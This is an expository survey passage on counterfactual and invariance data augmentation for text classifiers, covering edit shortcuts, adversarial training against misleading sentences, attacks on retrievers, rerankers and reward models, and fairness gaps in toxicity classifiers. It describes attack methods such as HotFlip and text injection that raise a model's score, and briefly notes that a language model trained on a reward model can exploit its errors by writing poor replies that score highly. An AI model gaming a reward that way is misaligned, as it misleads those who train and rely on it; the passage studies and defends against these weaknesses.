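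When annotators supply the label, a word's estimated effect on it includes their prejudices. In CivilComments, Bansal and Sharma estimated that the word "gay" raised the probability of a toxic label by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13. They suspect annotator bias, since neither word should make a comment toxic. Training a classifier to match these estimates would reproduce the bias, so their method also lets developers set the target effect to zero.

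## Training on a narrow set of edits

Correctly labeled edited texts can still mislead a classifier if all the edits in the training data are alike. In the SNLI dataset, for example, the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from a sentence about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. An editor can turn it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a classifier can label all the edited pairs correctly by comparing verbs, without learning to compare numbers. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses this example to explain why counterfactually augmented data often fails to improve accuracy on texts from new sources.

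### When editors change only some of the core features

Joshi and He analyse the problem in a linear model with the same kind of label, noise and least-squares training as the earlier two-feature example. The features now fall into three groups, and a single number can stand for each group without changing the result:

x₁ = √a · y + n₁ (core, edited)  
x₂ = √(1 − a) · y + n₂ (core, never edited)  
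x₃ = y + n₃ (spurious)

The core signal has a total squared norm of 1, and a is the share of it that the edits change, so a = 0.5 means editors change half of the core signal. The training data is unlimited.

An edit moves x₁ to where it typically lies under the opposite label, leaves x₂ and x₃ unchanged, and reverses the label. In the original texts, x₂ times the label averages √(1 − a). The edited copies have the same x₂ but the opposite label, so their average is −√(1 − a), and the average over both sets is zero. x₃ times the label also averages zero over both sets, as do the products of x₁ with x₂ and x₃. Least squares therefore gives x₂ and x₃ a weight of zero, so it ignores the spurious feature, as intended, but also the unedited core feature.

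To find out when incomplete editing is worse than none, Joshi and He consider test data in which x₃ is pure noise. They measure how far a classifier's output is, in average squared difference, from that of a classifier trained on edits to all the core features. For ordinary training, this error is 1/6. For incomplete edits, they obtain

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a

which exceeds 1/6 whenever a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. With half of the core signal edited, the formula gives 1/3, twice the error of ordinary training.

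The proof contains a mistake, however. Since x₁ and x₂ both depend on y, they are correlated in the test data, and one step of the proof leaves this correlation out. Including it changes the error to

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

and lowers the threshold to 0.5. Editing half of the core signal then gives an error of exactly 1/6, the same as no augmentation. Augmentation can still do harm, but only if the edits reach less than half of the signal.

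The threshold is the same when measured by accuracy. The table shows the model's results on test data in which the spurious feature predicts the label as it did in training, is unrelated to the label, or predicts the opposite label.

| Training | Spurious feature as in training | No relation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| A quarter of the core signal edited | 69% | 69% | 69% |
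| Half edited | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| All edited | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The threshold therefore depends on the test data. Even a few edits are better than none if the spurious feature reverses in that data, but ordinary training works better than even complete editing if the feature stays reliable.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for the cross-entropy loss. As in the toy classifier, the two texts in a pair push the weight of an unedited feature in opposite directions, while both push towards a larger weight on the edited one. A sentiment classifier trained on pairs that differ only in "good" and "bad" may therefore ignore the context that makes "Is it a good movie ????" sound ironic. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the same neglect of unedited causal features "myopia".

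### What RoBERTa learned from one kind of edit

To see whether this happens in a real network, Joshi and He sorted the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for SNLI into six kinds. The three kinds common enough to train on were replacing single words, inserting words, and replacing whole phrases. For each of these, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions, and compared this model with one trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with different random seeds. Each test set contains the original examples and one kind of edit.

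| Trained on | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantifiers | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

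Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by 7.4 points on word replacements and 14.3 points on negation. It also helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements had the mildest side effects. Joshi and He attribute this to how broad the category is, since a new phrase can contain many kinds of change.

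Some of these losses depend on which examples were in the training set. In repeat runs with five different samples of the data, the model trained on word replacements did better than the ordinarily trained model on every kind of edit. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy, from 66.8% to 57.8% on negation and from 75.1% to 71.1% on word replacements. The negation test has only 80 examples, so its exact figures are uncertain.

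The losses also disappeared in an experiment where ordinary examples made up most of the data. The training set had 7,000 examples, of which 700 (10%) were edited, the same number as in the smaller experiment. The model trained with insertions did at least as well as the ordinarily trained model on all six tests, including negation, where both scored 77.3%. The harm in the smaller experiment therefore came from the edited examples' large share of the data. The ordinary examples presumably kept the other core features useful.

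Results were similar on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained only on edited examples, so Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 ordinary training examples with edited ones. Using negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by two to three points, not much more than the variation between runs. Using word replacements improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested.

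Combining different kinds of edit helped more than adding more of the same mixture. When the researchers kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples but increased the number of kinds of edit from one to six, accuracy rose on MNLI, which covers a wider range of texts. But when they kept adding edited data, its advantage over ordinary examples disappeared at around 2,000 examples. With the full edited dataset, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% for the same number of ordinary examples, while BERT scored about the same either way (60.2% and 59.7%). RoBERTa had more pretraining, so it may already have been able to learn most of the same things from ordinary examples.

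### Shortcuts that editors add

The habits of people who edit texts can also create new spurious features. For example, inserting "not" is an easy way to make a statement contradict a sentence. Statements with a negation word were already more likely to be contradictions in SNLI, and Joshi and He found that the edited data made this imbalance worse.

Training on counterfactually augmented data, which is meant to reduce reliance on spurious features, made the models rely more on negation words. One test appends "and false is not true" to a statement, which adds a negation word without changing the correct label. Accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary examples and 49.6% after training on the same amount of edited data. On MNLI examples that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training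 on edited data.

The edits strengthened another shortcut in the data, which is to assume that a statement follows from a sentence if they share most of their words. Because editors change as little as possible, most words in an edited statement also appear in the sentence it accompanies. Among statements that shared more than 90% of their words with the sentence, the proportion correctly labelled as following from it was even higher than before. The researchers could not show that this affected the models, because both kinds of training gave less than 10% accuracy on the HANS examples designed to expose the shortcut, which left little room for a further drop.

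### Learning the marks of the generator

Programs that edit text follow more rigid patterns than people do. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage, using a program called AddSent that appends a misleading sentence to the passage. One passage says that quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. AddSent added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model answered "Jeff Dean", although the correct answer was still "John Elway".

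Training on passages with an added sentence is a form of invariance training, because the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, a neural network from before BERT, on both original passages and passages with an added sentence. They measured F1, which here reflects the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on passages changed by AddSent and fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1, on unchanged passages.

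The researchers then changed the program to put the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage and to use different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model's F1 was now 39.2, only about five points above the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, rather than to check whether a sentence answers the question.

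Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two habits in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF, with pretrained word representations, on data in which 20% of the examples contained a misleading sentence. Their own generator, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random position and draws the fake answer from all answers of the same type in the training data. The table gives F1 scores.

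| Training data | Unchanged passages | Sentence at end | Sentence at beginning | Random position | Beginning, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

For the model trained with AddSent, moving the misleading sentence to the beginning lowered F1 by almost 28 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another five, so position was the more important cue. When the sentence appeared at a random position, 77% of this model's wrong answers came from it.

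The generator did not have to cover every position to prevent this. Wang and Bansal also trained a model with the misleading sentence always in the middle, and it scored over 74 when the sentence was at either end. The middle is probably a less useful cue because its distance from the beginning and end varies with passage length, whereas the last sentence is always at the same distance from the end.

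Even with varied training data, F1 on unchanged passages was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary training. Adding the information about synonyms and antonyms to AddSentDiverse training raised F1 to 84.5 on unchanged passages and to 78.9 on passages with the misleading sentence at the end. With ordinary training, the same information raised F1 on passages with the misleading sentence only from 42.5 to 44.6. Without misleading sentences in training, the model had few examples from which to learn how to use the information.

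A text classifier runs a similar risk when a program's typical edits predict the label. If a program turns positive reviews into negative ones mainly by inserting "not", the classifier can learn that "not" means negative, and that rule fails on "not bad". Test examples made with the same program cannot detect the problem, because the rule works on them too.

### Transfer between kinds of attack

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) examined the same question in more recent models that give a text a score instead of a label. The retriever, based on BERT, finds passages relevant to a search query by comparing vectors. The reranker, based on Qwen3-0.6B, processes the query and a passage together to assess relevance more closely. The reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rates a language model's reply to a prompt.

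Three of the attacks repeatedly edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected reply until it scores higher than the preferred one:

- random edits insert, delete or swap characters and words;
- HotFlip uses the model's gradients to find replacements that raise the score;
- a language model proposes replacements that fit the context.

Two other attacks insert new text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or a preferred reply, and it succeeds if the score rises at all. Query injection, which applies only to search, adds the query itself to an irrelevant passage.

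For most of these attacks, the researchers trained models with a penalty that applies when the changed text x′ scores higher than the original x:

max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The penalty applies only when an edit raises the score. This makes sense when the edit adds irrelevant text, but it is different from requiring equal outputs. Paraphrase training uses a consistency penalty, (s(x) − s(x′))², which applies whether the score rises or falls. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the word vectors much as FreeLB does.

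The table gives results for the reranker at medium training strength. The attacks could take up to 512 steps and usually succeeded, so the number of steps they needed is more informative than their success rate. The average number of steps counts each failed attack as 512. The last column averages scores on ordinary search tasks.

| Training | Steps, random edits | Steps, HotFlip | Steps, language model | Success, sentence injection | Success, query injection | Task score |
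|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.1% | 61.5 |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.1% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 3.0% | 61.5 |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.3% | 62.2 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.6% | 62.3 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Training on random edits or HotFlip also protected the reranker against the other two editing attacks, but not against injected sentences. Injection training nearly eliminated successful injections but made the editing attacks slightly easier. Across several training strengths, stronger training on random edits correlated with more successful sentence injections (rank correlation 0.32), and stronger injection training correlated with random-edit attacks that took fewer steps (−0.20). The significance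 tests were designed to detect only improvements, so they do not show whether these adverse effects could be due to chance.

For the reward model, by contrast, injection training raised the number of steps more than PGD did, from 98 to 163 for random edits and from 94 to 142 for HotFlip. Whether invariance to one kind of change carries over to another therefore depends on the model as well as on the two kinds of change. The three models also differed in size, training data and task, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

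Paraphrase training comes closest to teaching a model to ignore changes of wording in general, yet it gave the least protection of the five single methods. Tamber and colleagues combined only the other four. The combined training gave broad protection for all three models, although training on one attack sometimes worked better against that attack. A HotFlip attack on the reranker took 178 steps after HotFlip training, compared with 151 after the combined training.

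Across the three models and six kinds of robustness training, 13 of the 18 task scores were at least as high as with ordinary training, and the largest drop was 0.6 points. The clearest gains were in search, while four of the six reward models scored slightly lower. Like clean accuracy, though, these scores are poor indicators of obstinate errors.

In a further experiment, the researchers used reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write better replies. A language model trained this way can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, for example by writing poor replies that score highly. Another language model compared the resulting replies. Those from models trained with a combined-training reward model won about 46% of comparisons against those from models trained with an ordinary one, and lost 39% to 43%. The advantage held even for a strongly trained reward model that fitted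 unmodified preference data slightly worse than the ordinary one, so its score on that data did not show the benefit of its robustness.

### More varied and freer edits

The experiments on SNLI and reading comprehension both suggest using more varied edits, but generating more text does not guarantee more variety. *CREST* (2023) tested automatically generated counterfactuals for sentiment classification. Adding valid ones equal to 4% of the IMDB data improved accuracy on every dataset from another source, by more than human-written counterfactuals did. At 85%, accuracy on these datasets started to fall, but it rose again when the generator covered the whole training set, so accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of generated data.

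The quality of the edits also matters. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers a task in which a review can have different sentiments towards, say, the food and the service. Training on counterfactuals made from word lists raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 64.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 86.8%. Counterfactuals from a language model that only received a prompt raised the two figures to 68.7% and 87.6%, and the paper's validated counterfactuals raised them to 74.6% and 88.4%. If the test pairs resemble the validated training examples, that resemblance may explain part of the larger gain.

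Howard and colleagues made their larger edits, called NeuroCounterfactuals, with a version of GPT-2 adapted to positive or negative film reviews. The model must mention the main things in the original sentence, such as "film" and "source material", but can otherwise write a new sentence with the opposite sentiment. In one variant, it also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original. The researchers trained RoBERTa on sentences from IMDB reviews and averaged the results of 30 runs. The table shows their comparison of training sets of equal size, where each augmented set had 2,203 counterfactuals.

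| Counterfactuals | Contrast sets (label-changing edits) | Twitter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Automatic minimal edits (Yang and colleagues, 2021) | 86.7% | 77.0% | 90.0% |
| Antonyms (Wang and Culotta) | 89.4% | 77.6% | 91.0% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, neutral opening kept | 90.0% | 78.7% | 91.9% |
| Human minimal edits (Kaushik and colleagues) | 92.8% | 80.3% | 91.9% |

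The freer texts worked better than automatic minimal edits, but human minimal edits worked as well as the freer texts or better on all three tests. The small size of the edits therefore doesn't fully explain why the automatic ones did worse. People probably vary their edits more than these programs do, and they can check that the label changes. Accuracy fell on nearly every test when Howard and colleagues removed the requirement to mention things from the original text, so an intermediate degree of similarity worked best.

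The generated labels were also unreliable. In a sample of 50 texts from the variant in the table, only about half had changed sentiment. The improvement may therefore come partly from the new vocabulary and sentence structures rather than from contrasts between labels. Increasing the number of these texts from 4,732 to 7,489 further improved accuracy on the contrast sets but not on Amazon reviews, which suggests that the extra texts taught RoBERTa little that was useful beyond films.

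In PairCFR, Qiu and colleagues add a contrastive loss without changing the edited texts. This loss makes the network's representations similar for texts with the same label and dissimilar for texts with different labels. Each training batch contains an original and its edited version along with many unrelated texts. The network can separate the pair using only the edited words, but it also needs other features to separate the unrelated texts. Batch size matters because in a small batch, the edited version makes up a larger share of the texts whose label differs from the original's.

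The PairCFR paper trained BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and one other pretrained model on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues, with seven to ten runs each. PairCFR had the highest accuracy on three of the four outside datasets for both sentiment and SNLI-style inference, although some gains were small. The training method can matter as much as whether the model sees edits. In the same comparison, T5 did worse on outside sentiment data when trained on human edits with the ordinary loss than when trained with a contrastive method that used no edited texts.

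### Transformations that change the label in a known way

Most augmentation uses transformations that preserve a text's label, but Harel-Canada and colleagues also trained with ones that change it. Some give the text a different label, as when "I love pizza" becomes "I hate pizza". Others combine two texts and their labels. If 60% of the words in a combined text come from an article about sport and 40% from one about business, the target is 0.6 for sport and 0.4 for business. An adaptive version combines texts from the classes that the model currently confuses most often.

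The researchers tested BERT on six datasets, three for topics and three for sentiment, with 10, 200 or 2,500 original examples per class. Label-changing transformations gave the highest accuracy in 16 of 18 cases. With 10 examples per class on IMDB, accuracy was 64.7% without augmentation, 76.2% with the best label-preserving method and 79.7% with the best label-changing one. With 2,500 examples, the figures were much closer, at 90.0%, 89.7% and 90.9%.

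This comparison favours the label-changing methods because it uses the best score from seven of them but from only two label-preserving methods. The most consistent gains also came from adaptive combinations of texts, not from antonyms or negation. Combining two reviews trains a classifier to weigh the evidence in a longer text, but does not directly train it to react when one decisive word changes.

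Resistance to attacks improved mainly for topic classification. In models trained on 10 examples per class, TextFooler's success rate fell from 69% to 60% on AG News and from 92% to 77% on DBpedia, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For sentiment classification, it fell from 86% to 56% on IMDB but rose from 48% to 55% on Amazon reviews and from 48% to 61% on Yelp. Each attack used only 100 texts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

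When Harel-Canada and colleagues applied one label-preserving and one label-changing transformation together, sentiment models became even easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time on Amazon reviews, 75% on Yelp and 89% on IMDB. Combined training had worked well for Tamber and colleagues, but each of their penalties targeted a specific attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues sampled from a broad collection of transformations, few of which resembled TextFooler's replacements.

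## False positives and differences between social groups and dialects

Many of the words that gain or lose weight when an abuse classifier is trained name groups of people. A wrong weight on one of these words leads to errors on comments from anyone who mentions that group. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The classifier had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity because words like it occur often in the toxic comments in its training data.

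A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. During training, the weight that the classifier gives an identity word tends to rise when editors change the word to change the label, and to fall when a program swaps the word and keeps the label.

### Edits that change the label

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on edited texts increases false positives for sexism and hate speech. They used BERT and logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word as the toy classifier does. They trained one version of each model on original texts only and another on a mixture of original and edited texts. For sexism, crowd workers had only turned sexist texts into harmless ones. For hate speech, expert annotators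 had also turned harmless texts into hateful ones.

The first test used posts mentioning gender or an identity group, taken from other sources. The second used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short cases written to expose errors in hate speech classifiers. For sexism, the second test used only the cases about women. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each cell gives the result for original texts, then for the mixture.

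| Task and test | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, other sources | BERT | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, other sources | Logistic regression | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
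| Hate speech, other sources | BERT | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, other sources | Logistic regression | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.61 |

Macro F1 rose in every row, but the false positive rate also rose in all but one. The first row covers 1,046 harmless posts and 1,178 sexist ones. After training on edits, BERT flagged about 220 more of the harmless posts and about 365 more of the sexist ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which F1 does not take into account.

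A classifier can also miss fewer posts but raise more false alarms because it flags texts more readily. This may explain most of the change in BERT's results on the HateCheck cases about women. It caught 59% of the sexist cases instead of 43%, but it also flagged 49% of the harmless ones instead of 32%, so both rates rose by almost the same amount. The share of sexist texts in the training data may have contributed, because it was 44% in the original set and 50% in the mixture. That cannot explain the results for hate speech, where the share of hateful texts fell slightly. A measure that does not depend on the threshold for flagging would help separate these explanations, but Sen and colleagues used only F1 and the two error rates.

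Their own explanation concerns the identity words. Suppose an editor makes "women can't drive" harmless by changing "women" to "tired people". As in the theory of incomplete edits, a classifier trained on this edit gives more weight to "women" as a sign of sexism and less to the context, which distinguishes an insult from "women deserve equal pay".

To test this explanation, the researchers trained more models on edits to identity words, on other edits such as inserting a negation, or on equal numbers of both. Among the BERT models, those trained only on edits to identity words had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing the two kinds of edits reduced false positives without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on posts from other sources. On gendered texts from the same source as the training data, logistic regression had a false positive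 rate for sexism of 0.35 with edits to identity words, 0.25 with mixed edits and 0.24 without edits.

The exception in the table also fits this explanation. BERT's false positive rate for hate speech on HateCheck fell from 0.24 to 0.08, and it no longer misclassified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". About 55% of the edits for hate speech changed words that express feeling, so BERT could learn to combine an identity word with the attitude expressed towards the group. Logistic regression cannot combine words in this way, and its false positive rate rose slightly after training on the same edits. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) later examined edits written by language models for detecting harmful language.

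### Swaps that keep the label

Garg and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by training a classifier to give the same score whichever group a comment mentions. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, is a consistency penalty for identity words. A program replaces each identity word in a comment x with a random other one, which gives x′, and training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

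Here g is the logit, the number that the classifier converts into a probability, like the sum s in the toy classifier. The logits of "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" were about 3.9 and −3.9, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 7.8. The same penalty on probabilities could never exceed 1, so pairing logits penalizes confident disagreements more heavily.

The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One replaces every identity word with the same marker, and the other adds copies of the comments with the identity words swapped and the original labels kept. They trained CNNs on Wikipedia comments using 35 identity words, kept 15 others for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. The test comments came from another internet forum.

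The first two columns of results show how much the probability of "toxic" changed when a program swapped identity words in short harmless comments. The last two show the average difference between groups in false positive rate and in detection rate (the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches).

| Training | Change, trained words | Change, other words | Gap in false positives | Gap in detection |
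|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| One marker for all identity words | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Logit pairing almost eliminated the differences for the words used in training but reduced them only slightly for other identity words. With λ = 5, it halved the gap in false positives but widened the gap in detection by more than a third. A weak penalty narrowed both gaps, but the classifier kept half of its original sensitivity to the trained words.

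The usual overall score, AUC, did not reflect any of this. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, and it was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method on Wikipedia comments.

A classifier can give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. When a single marker replaced all identity words, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" each received a 61% probability of being toxic, which produced two false positives instead of one. Logit pairing with λ = 5 gave each sentence a 14% probability.

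Swapping one identity term for another sometimes changes the correct label. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. A harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic if the phrase is changed to "white power". A classifier trained to ignore the swap gives both versions the same label, so it gets one wrong. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric.

To see how much asymmetric pairs mattered, the researchers compared the errors of logit pairing with those of ordinary training. Among toxic comments with identity words, logit pairing missed 83 that the ordinary classifier had caught and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric versions, compared with none of the 20. Asymmetry therefore accounts for about a third of the newly missed comments, and in the other 56 the toxicity did not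 depend on which group the comment named. The ordinary classifier may have caught many of those 56 only because the identity word raised the score above 0.5. Removing the identity word's effect corrects false positives, but it also leaves the classifier to rely on the rest of the comment, which it recognised poorly.

Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. But with λ = 1, the average change in score for a swapped word in a toxic comment still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The training had made the vectors for the swapped words similar. With λ = 5, their average cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training. A network that represents "gay" and "straight" in nearly the same way can hardly distinguish them in any comment, including those the penalty never covered.

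HateCheck gives some idea of how many exceptions a designer has to consider. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 421 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a group keep the same label for all seven groups. The other 132 apply only to certain groups, mostly because they contain reclaimed slurs or harmless words that look like slurs. These proportions reflect the design of the test, so they don't show how common such cases are in real comments.

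### Certified training and gaps between groups

Certified training may reduce errors about groups, though its designers did not intend this. Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained a CNN with IBP and BERT with SAFER on two tasks, detecting toxic comments in a dataset from Jigsaw and identifying people's occupations from their biographies.

For a group measure, they took the rate for each group, r₁ to r_k, and the overall rate r, and added up the differences:

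|r₁ − r| + |r₂ − r| + … + |r_k − r|

The equalised-odds gap is this sum for false positive rates plus the same sum for detection rates. It is zero when both rates are the same for every group. For the Jigsaw data, the groups were comments mentioning different genders or sexual orientations.

| Training on Jigsaw | AUC | False positive gap | Detection gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
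| CNN, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 |
| CNN, IBP | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| CNN, IBP with gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 |
| BERT, SAFER with gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 |

IBP narrowed the gap by almost two-thirds. Three methods designed to reduce bias left the gap between 0.491 and 0.525 when used without IBP. However, IBP also lowered AUC from 0.957 to 0.913, a drop that SAFER avoided.

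On the biographies, the measure covered only differences in detection between men and women. IBP barely changed this gap (0.131 to 0.127) and lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 74.3%. SAFER reduced the gap from 0.148 to 0.134 and lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 74.4%. Removing the direction associated with gender from the word vectors reduced the CNN's gap to 0.106 and lowered its accuracy less, to 76.7%.

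The synonym lists contained few direct swaps between groups. For example, "girl" could become "girls" or "women" but not "boy". Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore added pairs such as "he" and "she". On the biographies, where the groups are men and women, this narrowed the gap as expected, to 0.104 with IBP and 0.097 with SAFER. On Jigsaw, the pairs widened the gap again, though it stayed well below the gap under ordinary training. The researchers suggest that pairs of male and female words help only with comments about men and women, while the measure also includes non-binary people and several sexual orientations.

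Another explanation consistent with the table is that, with IBP, the gap widened simply because the classifier flagged more comments. The whole increase came from false positives, whose gap rose from 0.005 to 0.062, while AUC recovered most of its loss. A gap of 0.005, summed over all the groups, means that no group's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by more than half a percentage point. The easiest way to achieve this is to flag hardly any harmless comments about anyone. IBP may have made the classifier flag fewer comments, and the gender pairs may have partly reversed this.

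The detection gap ignores how high the detection rates are, so it can shrink when a classifier catches fewer toxic comments about every group. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments about one group, 60% about another and 70% overall, which gives a gap of 0.2. If training lowers these rates to 20%, 15% and 17.5%, the gap falls to 0.05, although the classifier now misses at least 80% of toxic comments about each group. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that detects nothing has a gap of zero. Their IBP model detected some toxic comments, since its gap was above zero, and its AUC shows that it still ranked comments fairly well. But they do not report detection rates for individual groups, so the size of any loss is unknown. They also chose training settings by a score that rewarded small gaps and high certified accuracy. When most comments are harmless, both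 criteria favour a classifier that rarely flags anything.

LIME, a method that estimates which words affect an output most by deleting words at random, provides some evidence about which words the models rely on. In 488 harmless comments that the ordinary CNN had flagged and the IBP model had not, words for gender appeared among the five most important words per comment 37 times for the ordinary CNN and 23 times for the IBP model. For BERT, on 182 such comments, the count fell from 69 to 37 with SAFER.

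This shift is in the intended direction, but for the CNN it can explain only a small part of the improvement. Gender words were among the top five in at most 37 of the 488 comments, so most of the corrected errors had other causes. The choice of texts also favours the robust models, because it leaves out comments on which they introduced an error. On the biographies, the counts fell from 626 to 500 with IBP and to 429 with SAFER. However, those counts are based on the top 50 words, and the median biography had only 72 words.

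False positive rates can mislead when considered without missed harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran HateCheck and its versions in other languages on guard models, which are language models that judge whether a text is safe. In Hindi written in Latin script, the Qwen3Guard model with 8 billion parameters flagged 19.9% of harmless cases, its lowest rate across eleven languages. But it also missed 77.1% of hateful statements that contained no slur, profanity or explicit insult, its highest rate. In English, the rates were 26.2% and 8.6%. False positives alone would suggest that the model treats Hindi speakers best. The study did not test invariance training, and its authors own, run or advise a company that develops moderation systems. *AfriGuard* (2026) also reports both excessive refusals and missed harm in guard models for African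 languages.

Gaps between groups also arise by chance. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the test contains 100 texts from each, the expected difference between the best and worst group is 9.2 percentage points, according to simulations by Sabadin and colleagues. With 400 texts from each group, it is still 4.6 points. A test needs about 200 texts per group to detect one group whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one whose rate is 5 points higher. These numbers apply separately to harmless and harmful texts.

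### Inflection and real dialect

A change of dialect is harder to treat as a transformation than a change of identity word, because it affects grammar, spelling and word meaning at once. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The errors came partly from the annotators' labels. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

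Biased labels affect invariance training too. If a program rewrites a correctly labelled text from standard English into a dialect and copies the label, the classifier trains on more correctly labelled dialect texts. If the program starts from a dialect text that an annotator wrongly called offensive, it copies the wrong label to the standard English version. A consistency penalty avoids copying labels, but it does not determine which version's score should change.

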